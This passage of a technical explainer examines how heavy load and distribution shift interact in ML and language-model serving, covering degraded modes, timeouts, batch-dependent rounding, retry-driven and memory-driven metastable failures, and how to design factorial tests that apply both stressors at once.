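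In *Compass*, Gravara, Herrera and Nastic (2026) studied a system that searches a document collection and passes the results to a language model. When the queue of requests grows, Compass switches to a faster configuration, which may use a smaller model or fewer documents. On a standard question set, one such switch cut 95th-percentile latency by a factor of 1.6 and lowered the answer score by 2%.

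Compass selects its acceptable configurations in advance by measuring their accuracy on sample questions. While the service runs, Compass monitors only the queue and the arrival rate. If a surge brings questions that the fast configuration answers badly, the controller will still select it, most often at the busiest times. MorphServe has a similar weakness because it ranks layers in advance by how much quantising each one changes the model's output, and the ranking may not hold for unfamiliar inputs. The quality figures for MorphServe, beLLMan and Compass therefore show how much quality a reduced mode loses on ordinary inputs, and the loss could be greater under shift.

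### Missing and stale inputs

Timeouts can accidentally give a model less information, as Compass does deliberately when it is configured to fetch fewer documents. The airline's assistant searches for the current refund rule before it answers, and a bank's fraud detector fetches the customer's recent purchases from a feature store, a database of model inputs. If the lookup is too slow, the system may continue with a default value, an older copy or nothing, or it may retry, which adds load. Continuing avoids a late answer, but the model then works from inputs that its developers may never have tested.

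Default values can change what an input means. Suppose 30% of transactions come from customers who made no purchase in the past hour, and 0.1% of these transactions are fraudulent. Under load, another 7% of transactions arrive with a purchase count of zero because the lookup timed out, and 1% of these are fraudulent. The fraud rate among all transactions showing zero is now 0.27%, almost three times the rate the model learned. This is concept drift, even though customers' behavior has not changed.

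Timeouts should do the most harm to requests that depend on new information. Suppose 20% of the assistant's searches time out. On familiar questions, the model is right 92% of the time with the search result and 85% without it, because it learned the usual rules in training. On questions about the new refund rule, it is right 90% of the time with the result and 10% without it. The timeouts then lower accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on familiar questions and 16 on questions about the new rule. The gap would widen if searches for the new rule were slower, for instance because the system had no stored copy of the results.

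The numbers above are invented, and the closest measurements come from video. *MoS* (2026) tested a language model that answers questions about live video under a time limit. Cutting the video's bitrate, the amount of data sent per second, by 58.4% lowered accuracy by 12.1%, and cutting it by 75.1% lowered accuracy by 26.3%. Tightening the latency target from 1,200 to 600 milliseconds lowered accuracy by between 10.3% and 30.2%. The bottleneck was the network rather than an overloaded processor, but as with a timeout, the model got worse input in exchange for getting it sooner. Real timeouts could reduce accuracy by less than this or more, depending on which lookups fail and what replaces them.

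### Rounding that depends on the batch

Load can change an answer even when the model, the prompt and all the lookups stay the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

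Batch size affects the order of addition. A kernel, the program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, usually divides its work to keep the hardware busy. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the batch contains one request, the kernel may split the sum between two processing units and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four requests, each unit has enough work without splitting a sum, and the kernel adds the numbers from left to right. Since busy servers tend to form larger batches, heavy load can change the order and therefore the rounding.

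The rounding differences are tiny, and most have no visible effect. But if two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can then diverge. This can happen even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

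Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, tested how realistic load changes a model's answers. They ran 350 requests one at a time through an 8-billion-parameter model, then ran the same requests with batching at six per second. In most of the answers they plotted, the two versions matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched to the end. After a first difference, the two versions usually had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

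Other experiments give very different rates. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) found that a batch of four changed 69.3% of 150 outputs within 128 tokens, while a repeat of the original run changed none of 60. Padding alone, which adds filler to bring inputs to a set length, changed 68.0%. The batch of four also used padded prompts, so batch size may not explain the whole effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. The output changed in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128, so a larger batch is not always more likely to change the output.

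A changed answer is not necessarily worse. Rounding has no obvious tendency to favour wrong tokens, so it should turn some wrong answers right as well as some right answers wrong. If 30 of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 27 from wrong to right, 57 results have changed but accuracy has fallen by only 0.3 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues cite score gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst of repeated runs of hosted models. Such gaps are a reason to distrust a single test run, but they do not show that scores fall as load rises. A software bug that appears only at certain batch sizes, by contrast, can make answers consistently worse.

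Shifted inputs might increase the number of changes by making the model's next-token predictions less certain. Suppose rounding changes one token in a thousand on familiar inputs and three in a thousand on shifted ones. The chance of at least one change in a 200-token answer is then 18% for familiar inputs and 45% for shifted ones. The extra changes may or may not reduce accuracy.

Operators can prevent batch effects by using batch-invariant kernels, but these are much slower. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if the same input gives exactly the same output, whatever the batch's size and contents. Such kernels cannot use some of the techniques that make ordinary ones fast. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 required a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use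 batch-invariant kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues report throughput losses of up to 74%, and in one example the time to generate the next token for each request in a batch rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

The capacity lost to batch-invariant kernels can do more harm than the rounding differences they prevent. If the kernels halve a server's speed, a utilisation of 45% rises to 90%, and the mean time in the system becomes eleven times as long by the simple queue formula. An operator who adopts them to improve reliability could remove harmless differences in wording but make answers late.

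Some methods add less overhead. CORUN pads every token-generation batch to the same size, which reduced the time to 32.6 milliseconds in the example above. LLM-42 generates tokens with the fast kernels, checks them in fixed-size groups, and redoes the work after any mismatch. More than half of its requests needed no correction.

A narrower fix works only at light load. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that two common 16-bit number formats produce different outputs from the same model and prompt. Recomputing the final layer more precisely when the top scores were close raised the rate at which the two formats' outputs matched exactly by 22 to 36 percentage points on one processor. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more.

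### Do smaller models lose more under shift?

Much of the concern about reduced modes rests on the conjecture that smaller or compressed models lose more accuracy under distribution shift than large ones do. If so, a system that switches to such a model when heavy load and distribution shift coincide would answer unfamiliar questions with the model that handles them worst. Testing the conjecture requires running both the large and the reduced model on both familiar and shifted inputs. The quality results for MorphServe, beLLMan and Compass do not include that comparison.

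Older work on image classifiers offers some support. Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, removed many of the weights from trained networks. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but it fell disproportionately on a small set of images, many of them unusual or noisy. The compressed networks were also more sensitive to corrupted images. This may be because many weights support common patterns and few support rare ones.

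In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2021) found the opposite for some pruning methods. These produced much smaller networks that matched or exceeded the full-sized ones on corrupted images, while more traditional methods did not. This suggests that the compression method matters as well as the final size. Both studies tested image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about language models with a few quantised layers.

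The game experiment by Shin and colleagues is consistent with the conjecture but does not test it, because they compared their small model with a scripted player rather than a larger trained model. The small model did worse in situations its own mistakes had created. However, one retrained version reproduced only 74% of the decisions in its newest training examples, so it may have been too weak to handle even familiar situations.

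Whether a compressed model loses more under shift also depends on the scale used to measure the loss. Suppose a full model scores 92% on familiar questions and 80% on shifted ones, while its compressed version scores 88% and 72%. The compressed model loses 16 points and the full model loses 12, but the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of about 2.9 for both. The airline would still care about the difference in points, because under shift the compressed model gives 28 wrong answers per 100, compared with the full model's 20.

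The conjecture is therefore plausible, but it may hold for only some ways of making a model cheaper to run. A separately trained small model may lack knowledge that a quantised copy of the large one keeps. Testing the conjecture on a particular service would also take a large sample, because even 1,000 independent questions in each of the four cells would be too few to distinguish the four-point difference in this example from zero.

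## How shifted inputs create load, and how the two feed each other

Unfamiliar inputs can add to a system's load as well as lower its accuracy. Each one may take more work to process, and a user who gets a wrong answer may ask again. An event can also change what people ask and strain the system's capacity at the same time.

### Events that bring both stressors

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in many US hospitals and left staff with less spare time. Many of these hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the records by the week of the first COVID-19 case,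 applied the same threshold throughout, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

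From the three weeks before the first case to the three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Losing low-risk patients can raise the share of patients who trigger alerts, but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered one, the share would have risen only to 14% and the count would have stayed at 953 a day. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, from the model misjudging a new disease, or from both.

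This load fell on nurses, who had more alerts to answer even though the computers had fewer patients to score. It came during a wave in which over a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients needed intensive care or died. The University of Michigan paused the alerts within four weeks of its first hospitalised COVID-19 patient, after nurses reported getting too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study is evidence that changed inputs created work, not that the alerts became less accurate. The burden also outlasted the emergency. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays, found that the model's second version still produced many alerts, with a low share of them correct.

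A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had a similar effect on the operators who support Waymo's driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. InsideEVs reported that a human operator has to review each request. This had worked in smaller outages, but this time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, the requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes stopped cars blocking intersections before Waymo suspended the service.

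Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the size of the effect is unknown. But its account describes a complete loop, in which unfamiliar intersections created work for operators and their late replies worsened the traffic the cars had to handle. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed with less hesitation, which should reduce the operators' load without adding operators.

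### Why an unfamiliar request can take more work

Load also depends on how much work each request needs, so a system can become overloaded even if the number of requests stays the same. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues studied outages at cloud providers and other companies. One they list, at the messaging company Ably in 2020, began with a spike in certain resource-intensive operations.

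An unfamiliar question can take a language model more computation because it needs a longer answer. Suppose a server spends nearly all its time generating text and runs at 60% utilisation. If the mean answer grows from 300 to 450 tokens, utilisation rises to 90%, and by the simple queue formula the mean time in the system becomes six times as long. Unfamiliar questions can also reduce load if the model replies "I don't know", which takes less computation.

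When a small model passes uncertain cases to a larger one, shift can raise the number of cases it passes on. Suppose the small model takes 0.1 seconds and the large one takes 1 second. If 10% of requests reach the large model, the average request takes 0.2 seconds of computation. If shift raises that share to 30%, the average doubles to 0.4 seconds and the large model's load triples. This happens only if the small model's confidence drops on the shifted inputs. If its confidence stays high when it is wrong, the load stays the same and the errors reach users.

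When a system passes uncertain cases to people, a rise in volume multiplies the effect of shift. Suppose the airline's assistant receives 1,000 chats an hour and passes 2% of them to staff, who spend six minutes on each. That takes two people. If the storm triples the number of chats, that alone raises the need to six people. If unfamiliar questions raise the share passed to staff to 10%, that alone raises it to ten. When both happen together, the airline needs 30 people, more than twice the 14 it would need if the two increases simply added.

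Vision systems can also need more computation when a scene is cluttered or unclear. Some object detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each one, so reflections on a wet road can add regions to classify. Many detectors also compare candidate boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. Going from 100 candidates to 300 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 44,850. Engineers often cap the number of candidates, which limits the delay but may discard a real object.

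### Wrong answers that return as new requests

A wrong answer can create load after the system has finished with it. Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, models a service whose dissatisfied users either ask again or give up. Let d be the chance that an answer fails the user, and r the chance that a user with a failed answer asks again (Sanabria writes ρ for r). Every task has a first attempt. It has a second with probability dr, a third with probability (dr)², and so on. The sum of this series is the average number of attempts:

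attempts per task = 1 ÷ (1 − dr)

Suppose r is 0.8 and the server runs at 80% utilisation when d is 0.10. The table shows what happens if shift raises d while the number of new tasks stays the same. The times come from the simple queue formula with a service time of 0.2 seconds.

| Chance that an answer fails (d) | Attempts per task | Utilisation | Mean time in system per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
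| 0.10 | 1.09 | 80% | 1.0 s |
| 0.20 | 1.19 | 88% | 1.6 s |
| 0.30 | 1.32 | 97% | 6.3 s |

Raising d from 0.10 to 0.30 adds 21% to the load. The harm this does depends on how busy the server already was. Starting from 80% utilisation, the share of answers later than two seconds rises from 14% to 73%, and the server reaches 100% utilisation at a d of 0.33. If the server had started at 40%, the same shift would have raised utilisation only to 48% and the share of late answers from 0.2% to 0.6%. The two stressors therefore interact strongly, even though heavy load does not make the model less accurate in this calculation.

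The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which seems doubtful under shift. A model that has never seen the new refund rule will probably get it wrong each time. Suppose that each question either always succeeds or always fails. A question that always fails then averages 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, attempts. Raising the share of such questions from 10% to 30% raises the average across all questions from 1.4 attempts to 2.2, which adds 57% to the load instead of 21%. However, real users may lose patience after a second failure, which would lower r.

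### When a cheaper model uses more capacity

Retries also change how much a reduced mode helps. In an example from Sanabria, a strong model takes 100 milliseconds per answer and never fails, while a weaker one takes 60 milliseconds and fails 60% of the time. With r at 0.8, the weaker model needs an average of 1.92 attempts, or 115 milliseconds, per task. Sanabria calls this combination a trap: switching to the weaker model during a surge worsens the capacity shortage, but the operator may not notice, because each query takes less time and the weaker model, which draws half the power, uses 42% less energy per task.

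Switching to the weaker model helps only if it fails rarely enough. At a d of 0.35, it needs 1.39 attempts and 83 milliseconds per task, which saves capacity. At a d of 0.50, the two models use equal capacity. A shift that raised d from 0.35 to 0.60 would therefore make the reduced mode harmful instead of helpful. This conclusion comes from arithmetic on Sanabria's model and is not a finding of the paper.

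The arithmetic also assumes that the strong model never fails, even on shifted inputs. If shift makes it fail 20% of the time, it uses 119 milliseconds per task, and the weaker model again uses slightly less capacity. With these service times, the weaker model uses more capacity only if its failure rate, d, exceeds 0.50 plus 0.6 times the strong model's. If the weaker model starts at 0.35 and the strong model at 0, a shift that hurt both equally would have to add more than 37.5 percentage points to each rate to cross that threshold. A much smaller shift would be enough if weaker models lose more accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, which is plausible but uncertain.

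Sanabria also follows a surge in which demand jumps from 20,000 to 33,300 requests a second. The strong model can complete only 30,000 a second, so the queue grows by 3,300 a second. The operator's system then switches everyone to the weaker model, which completes 50,000 a second, but 24,000 of those come back as retries, so the queue grows by 7,300 a second. If d were 0.35 instead of 0.60, only 14,000 would come back, and the queue would shrink by 2,700 a second.

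Retries can keep the reduced mode on after the surge has ended. Suppose the system returns to the strong model once fewer than 2,200 requests are in progress. At the normal demand of 20,000 a second, the weaker model settles at about 2,310 requests in progress when d is 0.60, so the system never switches back. If d were 0.35, it would settle at about 1,670, and the strong model would return. A shift that outlasts the surge could cause the first outcome, which Sanabria calls a latch.

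These results depend on the simplifying assumptions that users retry instantly, that a request's remaining service time doesn't depend on how long it has already run, and that the queue follows its average path without random variation. Sanabria also applied the model to menus of language models from five providers, and found that 14 of 72 combinations of language model and customer type were in the trap. The speeds and prices came from public data, but Sanabria assumed the retry rates, so the count does not show how often the trap occurs in practice.

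### Overload that continues after its cause has gone

Retries can sustain an overload indefinitely. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term metastable failure for an overload that the system's own reactions sustain after its trigger has gone. The paper distinguishes three states. A stable system recovers from a temporary overload by itself. A vulnerable system handles its current load, but a large enough trigger can push it into the third state, metastable failure, in which it stays busy but does little useful work.

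Huang and colleagues described 22 such failures at 11 organisations, one from inside Twitter and the rest from a search of hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported failures. Load spikes were among the triggers in about 35% of them, and engineers' errors, including latent bugs, in about 45%. The researchers relied on their own judgement where reports lacked detail. Brooker (2021) objected in a blog post that the original paper overstated its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well.

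Operators often accept vulnerability in exchange for efficiency. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service accept up to 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. A distribution shift could cause part of the same overload, because the cache stores answers to questions that were frequent in the past. When the service receives 2,000 requests a second, 200 reach the database. If new questions lower the cache's share from 90% to 80%, 400 reach the database, which is more than it can handle, so requests time out and are retried.

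Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, produced a retry-driven failure in the serving program vLLM. Calls arrived at 0.6 times the server's capacity, except during a 107-second pulse at 2.7 times capacity. The client abandoned each attempt after 120 seconds and made up to four attempts per call. Without retries, a 7-billion-parameter model recovered within nine minutes of the pulse. With retries, none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the pulse received an answer, because four attempts per call had raised the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity. The server completed work at over 95% of its capacity throughout, but that work was for attempts the client had already abandoned. Two other models also failed to recover with retries.

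Even when the abandoned work was cancelled, service did not recover in any run with retries on, and clients received between 12% and 38% of the later answers. A typical retry waited in the queue until less than half a second before its 120-second deadline, began processing, and then went to the back of the queue as another retry.

Recovery also depended on the size of the pulse. After a pulse of 1.5 times capacity, which left 54 seconds of unfinished work, all three models recovered despite retries. After a pulse of 2 times capacity, which left 107 seconds, one of the three did not. Zhang and Wang used random text as prompts and did not vary how unfamiliar it was. But if shift made each call take 30% more processing time, their figures imply that the smaller pulse would leave 102 seconds of work, close to the backlog from which one model did not recover.

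Two measures restored service. A retry budget refused retries beyond 10% of first attempts, and coalescing connected each retry to the work already under way for the same call. Neither is designed for users who retry because an answer was wrong. By then the server has finished the original request, so coalescing can't connect the retry to it. If the user rewords the question, the retry budget counts it as a first attempt.

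### Wrong answers and late answers together

Users may retry after both wrong and late answers. Suppose they ask again with probability 0.8 in either case, and errors and lateness are independent. The share of answers that come back is then

0.8 × [1 − (1 − d) × (1 − share late)]

The share of late answers comes from the simple queue formula, again with a service time of 0.2 seconds and a two-second deadline. The rate of new tasks that the server can sustain is the rate of completed answers minus the rate of answers that come back. The last two columns show this sustainable rate as a percentage of the server's capacity.

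| Utilisation | Late answers | New tasks sustained, d = 0.10 | New tasks sustained, d = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2% | 54% | 45% |
| 70% | 5% | 62% | 51% |
| 80% | 14% | 66% | 55% |
| 90% | 37% | 59% | 50% |
| 95% | 61% | 46% | 40% |

Beyond about 80% utilisation, a busier server can handle fewer new tasks, because more of its answers arrive late and those tasks are retried. If new tasks arrive at 60% of capacity and d is 0.10, the server settles at about 67% utilisation. But if a burst pushes utilisation past about 89%, the server can no longer keep up, and lateness and retries keep growing after the burst ends. Bronson and colleagues call such a system vulnerable.

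When d is 0.30, the server can sustain at most 55%, so the shift overloads it without any extra customers. Correcting the model afterwards may not end the overload. Once every answer is late, each task takes an average of five attempts whether or not the answers are right, and the load is three times the server's capacity. The operator would then have to reduce the load as well as correct the model.

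This illustrative calculation combines Sanabria's retry formula with the queue formula, and nobody has measured these numbers. It assumes that the queue adjusts instantly to every change in load and that a late answer takes as much computation as one that arrives on time. The loop would be weaker if users waited longer before retrying or gave up sooner.

### Overload that memory sustains

Language-model servers can also enter a metastable failure without any retries, because every request in progress takes up memory. A server's key-value cache stores intermediate results for each token of the prompt and the answer, so a request needs more memory as its answer grows. Suppose the cache holds 12,000 tokens and the server admits ten requests with 1,000-token prompts. All ten fit at first, but the cache is full once each answer reaches 200 tokens. The server must then evict some requests, discarding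 their stored results and restarting them later.

*Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) models this process mathematically. In the model, repeated evictions can reduce the server's throughput by up to half, and the loss is greatest when answers are long compared with prompts. The model assumes that requests are always waiting and that their lengths are fixed, and it omits prompt processing time. Throughput suffers when requests have identical lengths, because their memory use peaks together, while some mixtures of lengths avoid the problem. An event that made thousands of people ask the same question could therefore cause more evictions than ordinary traffic of the same volume, though this is an inference from the model.

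AI agents, which alternate between calling a language model and using tools such as a search engine, depend even more on stored results. Each call resends the whole conversation so far, and the server can skip most of the processing if it still has the results from the previous call. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) found that prompt processing for a typical mid-session call took about 0.15 seconds with stored results and about 2 seconds without them.

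The main experiment compared 12 pairs of 90-minute runs. Both runs in a pair received the same basic stream of sessions, at about 70% of the server's capacity, but one also received a five-minute burst. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded until the end. In two pairs both runs degraded, and in one neither did. The healthy runs reused about 95% of their prompt tokens and ended with fewer than ten sessions in progress, while the degraded runs reused 10% to 13% and ended with over 100.

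The failure sustains itself because slower calls keep sessions open longer, so more sessions compete for the same memory. The server discards each session's stored results before its next call and has to recompute them, which slows every call further. Huang and Liu estimate that the server can complete about 0.05 sessions a second with stored results and about 0.013 without them. The normal arrival rate of 0.035 was therefore 70% of capacity before the burst and about 270% afterwards. When they switched off the reuse of results and lowered the load to match, the backlog from a burst shrank again in every run.

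Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, found the same pattern in SGLang, another serving program. Their server recovered from a ten-minute surge that raised arrivals by 33%, but not from one that doubled them. In the hour after the larger surge, it completed 17 useful sessions, compared with 138 an hour without a surge. This failure was hard to predict from utilisation, because the server had been using only a twelfth of its maximum prompt-processing speed before the surge. Stored results had made most of that processing unnecessary.

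Both teams ended the failure by removing sessions already in progress. Lu and colleagues restored service within two minutes when they terminated the sessions that a burst had added. Huang and Liu restored it within six minutes in every collapsed run by suspending sessions between calls. Limiting new sessions alone worked in only two of eight runs.

In these experiments the trigger was extra sessions, but a shift in the content of sessions could use up the same memory. In one of Huang and Liu's runs, the open conversations needed about 60% of the available memory before the burst and 140% ten minutes after it began. If unfamiliar tasks doubled the average conversation length, the memory needed would rise from 60% to 120% with no extra sessions. Slow tools could increase it further. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, longer waits for tools made memory for stored results more likely to run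 out before other resources did. During a storm, the airline's agents might face longer conversations about an unfamiliar rule and slower searches for free seats, and both would keep more text in memory for longer.

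## Designing a test that applies both stressors at once

The experiments on retries and memory varied the amount of traffic but not how familiar its content was. To learn whether shift and load interact in a particular system, a tester has to set each one separately and grade the answers. A factorial test runs every combination of the chosen levels of each stressor. The airline's four-cell table is the smallest example, and adding levels shows where reliability starts to fall.

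### Fix the success measure and the deadline

The tester should define success before seeing any results, because a deadline chosen afterwards could favour one configuration. *MAServeBench* (2026), a test of servers that run teams of AI agents, sets each deadline at 1.5 times the 95th-percentile time at low load and measures the share of all arriving tasks that finish on time. At the highest load on its ordinary workload, doubling the limit on simultaneous requests from 64 to 128 raised the server's token output by 14.6% but lowered the rate of on-time tasks by 22.5%. A tester who counted only tokens would have picked the worse setting. Deadlines based on a machine's own speed work for such comparisons, but if users have a real deadline, such as a train's departure, the tester should use that.

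The tester also has to record correctness and lateness for each request, because multiplying their separate averages can give a misleading result. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. If an answer came late, the system rejected the sample. When the model could reason before answering, 45% of its answers met a deadline of 2.1 seconds. But the late answers would have been worth about five times as much as the on-time ones, because the model tended to take longest when its answer mattered most. Multiplying the on-time share by the average value of an answer predicted a gain of 0.073 per decision, about three times the actual gain of 0.023.

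If users tend to ask again after a wrong answer, the time until they get a correct one may be a better measure. *Accuracy Is Speed* (2026) counts this time from the first attempt and includes every retry, up to a fixed number of attempts.

### Choose the shift levels

Recorded traffic from an unusual period, such as the last storm, is the most realistic source of shifted inputs. But it mixes several kinds of shift, and someone has to work out the correct answers for those inputs.

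Graded perturbations avoid both problems. The tester alters familiar questions by increasing amounts, for instance by changing a date format and then adding an irrelevant sentence. The right answer stays the same, and each altered question can be compared with the original. Because the right answer doesn't change, these perturbations cannot reproduce concept drift. To test that, the airline would have to change the refund rule in the documents its assistant searches and write a new answer key.

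A held-out group is a topic, site or period that developers leave out when they build a system. It provides natural shift with known answers, but the tester cannot adjust the size of the shift. The airline also cannot hold a topic out of a language model that another company trained.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) found that agents' sensitivity to perturbations depended more on which information was altered than on how it was altered. A test that rewords only the user's message could therefore miss a weakness to strange search results.

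Testers should also grade difficulty without consulting the model under test. Barazandeh and colleagues used two simple decision rules, calling a decision easy if both rules chose the best action, conflicting if only one did, and hard if neither did. Only 2.5% of decisions were hard before selection, so they sampled 160 decisions from each level. Equal sampling gives enough hard cases to study, but testers must then weight each level by its real share to describe ordinary traffic.

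In some systems, the two stressors cannot vary separately because a change in workload is itself a distribution shift. *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift* (2025) tested one such system, a model that detects the gradual decline of long-running software. Its accuracy was 58% when the workload changed repeatedly. A factorial test of this model would need some other kind of shift, such as a new version of the software it monitors.

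### Set load as a fraction of measured capacity

Load levels should be fractions of measured capacity, such as 30%, 70% and 90%, because fifty requests a second may be trivial for one server and too many for another. Meta's tool Vanguard measures this capacity by raising the request rate, in large steps at first. It halves the steps as response times approach the SLO limits, lowers the rate after a sustained violation, and stops when its recent capacity estimates agree.

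Realistic inputs improved these estimates more than any refinement of the search. For recommendation models, Abdelfattah and colleagues report errors of up to 30% with synthetic requests and 2% to 6% with recorded traffic. They also switched off Vanguard's features one at a time across 14 models:

| Version of Vanguard | Average error in estimated capacity |
| --- | --- |
| All features on | 5.2% |
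| No recorded traffic | 31.6% |
| No allowance for warm-up | 27.4% |
| No sending on a fixed schedule | 18.7% |

The errors are measured against the throughput each model reached in the week after launch, which could be below its true capacity if demand never reached that capacity. The study covers one company and leaves out generative models, which gave less repeatable results in preliminary tests. Its tests usually ran on isolated machines, and sharing a machine with other models can cut throughput by 10% to 25%.

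Capacity measured with last month's recorded traffic could be wrong for a storm if the requests differ, just as capacity measured with synthetic requests can be wrong for real ones. The tester should therefore measure capacity separately at each shift level. Suppose a familiar request takes 0.1 seconds and a shifted one 0.125, so the server can complete ten familiar requests a second or eight shifted ones. At seven requests a second, utilisation is 70% with familiar requests and 87.5% with shifted ones. By the simple queue formula, the mean time in the system is 0.33 seconds for familiar requests and 1 second for shifted ones.

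Sending both kinds of request at seven a second shows what would happen if the same number of passengers asked unfamiliar questions. But part of the measured interaction would come from the extra work that shifted requests create. To find out whether an equally busy server harms shifted requests more, the tester should send them at 5.6 a second, which is 70% of the server's capacity for them. The airline can run both comparisons by adding one cell to its test.

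### Send requests on a schedule

*Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of load generator and reports a "vast difference" in how systems behave under them. A closed generator sends a new request only after an earlier one finishes, while an open generator sends requests without waiting.

A closed load generator understates overload because it sends fewer requests when the server slows down. Suppose 50 simulated users each wait for a reply, then spend 10 seconds reading it before sending another request. If replies take 1 second, the users together send about 4.5 requests a second. If replies slow to 15 seconds, they send only 2 a second, less than half the original load.

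A generator that waits for each reply before sending the next request also fails to record the delays that unsent requests would have had, an error performance engineers call coordinated omission. Suppose a server freezes for 10 seconds and then answers everything at once. If this generator normally sends ten requests a second, it records one slow answer. An open generator, which keeps sending on schedule, records about 100 delayed answers, 80 of them delayed by more than two seconds.

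Some speed tests define load as the number of simulated users, which has the same weakness. In *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), raising the number of users from 24 to 96 left completed agent requests at about 600 per three minutes. The extra users were mostly waiting, so they added little demand.

Still, real users and agents wait for replies within a conversation. *LLMRunner* (2026) simulates this with pauses in which each user reads an answer and writes a follow-up. A reasonable compromise is to start new conversations on a schedule that doesn't depend on the server's state and let each conversation wait for its own replies. If the tester reuses the same start times in every cell, chance differences in arrivals cannot distort the comparison.

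The program that sends the requests can be too slow. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, tested several such programs against a simulated server that replied almost instantly. When asked for 1,000 requests a second, two common single-process programs sent only 146 and 443. Single-process programs added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds to the measured response times. The researchers' own program, which spreads the work over several processes, sent all 1,000 and added 0.63 milliseconds. A tester can check for this problem by comparing actual with planned sending times, and by running the sender against a dummy server before the real test.

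The test also needs a set rule for retrying failed requests. *ContinuityBench* (2026), which tests whether conversations survive a switch between AI providers, retried failed requests at fixed intervals in early trials and set off a retry storm. It then switched to longer, partly random waits.

The same data set can produce different loads. Chandrasekar and Kramberger found that two programs using one public collection of conversations differed by 50% in how much input text they processed, partly because they shortened and sampled prompts differently. The tester should therefore fix the exact prompts. *ServerBench* (2026), for example, replays inputs that preserve the structure of recorded coding sessions but not the original tasks. Such inputs are suitable for testing speed, but testing correctness requires questions with gradable answers.

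### Randomise the order and grade the answers

If the tester runs all the light-load cells in the morning and all the heavy-load ones in the afternoon, anything else that changes during the day looks like an effect of load. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026), a security study on a shared server, had this problem in one experiment, which tested eight load conditions one after another over about 2.5 hours. Because background traffic might have changed in that time, the researchers repeated three of the conditions in 15 rounds, each containing all three. For the airline, each round would contain every combination of shift and load in a new random order. With three levels of each and 15 minutes per cell, one round takes two and a quarter hours.

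Each cell needs a warm-up that the tester leaves out of the results. Abdelfattah and colleagues found that throughput in the first two to five minutes differed substantially from its later level. According to *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a language-model server also performs better until its cache fills up, because it does not yet have to evict any requests. If every cell uses the same questions, the server may reuse results from an earlier cell, so the tester should clear the cache between cells and warm the server up with different questions.

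The server's own clock may be unreliable under stress. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) found that timing measurements on a small computer could fail while the model kept running. Recording times on a separate machine guards against this.

The tester should save every answer produced under load, including the late ones, and grade them after the run so that grading takes no capacity from the server. Graders should not know which test condition an answer came from. The tester should also log which model, precision and search results were used for each answer, because these may change with load.

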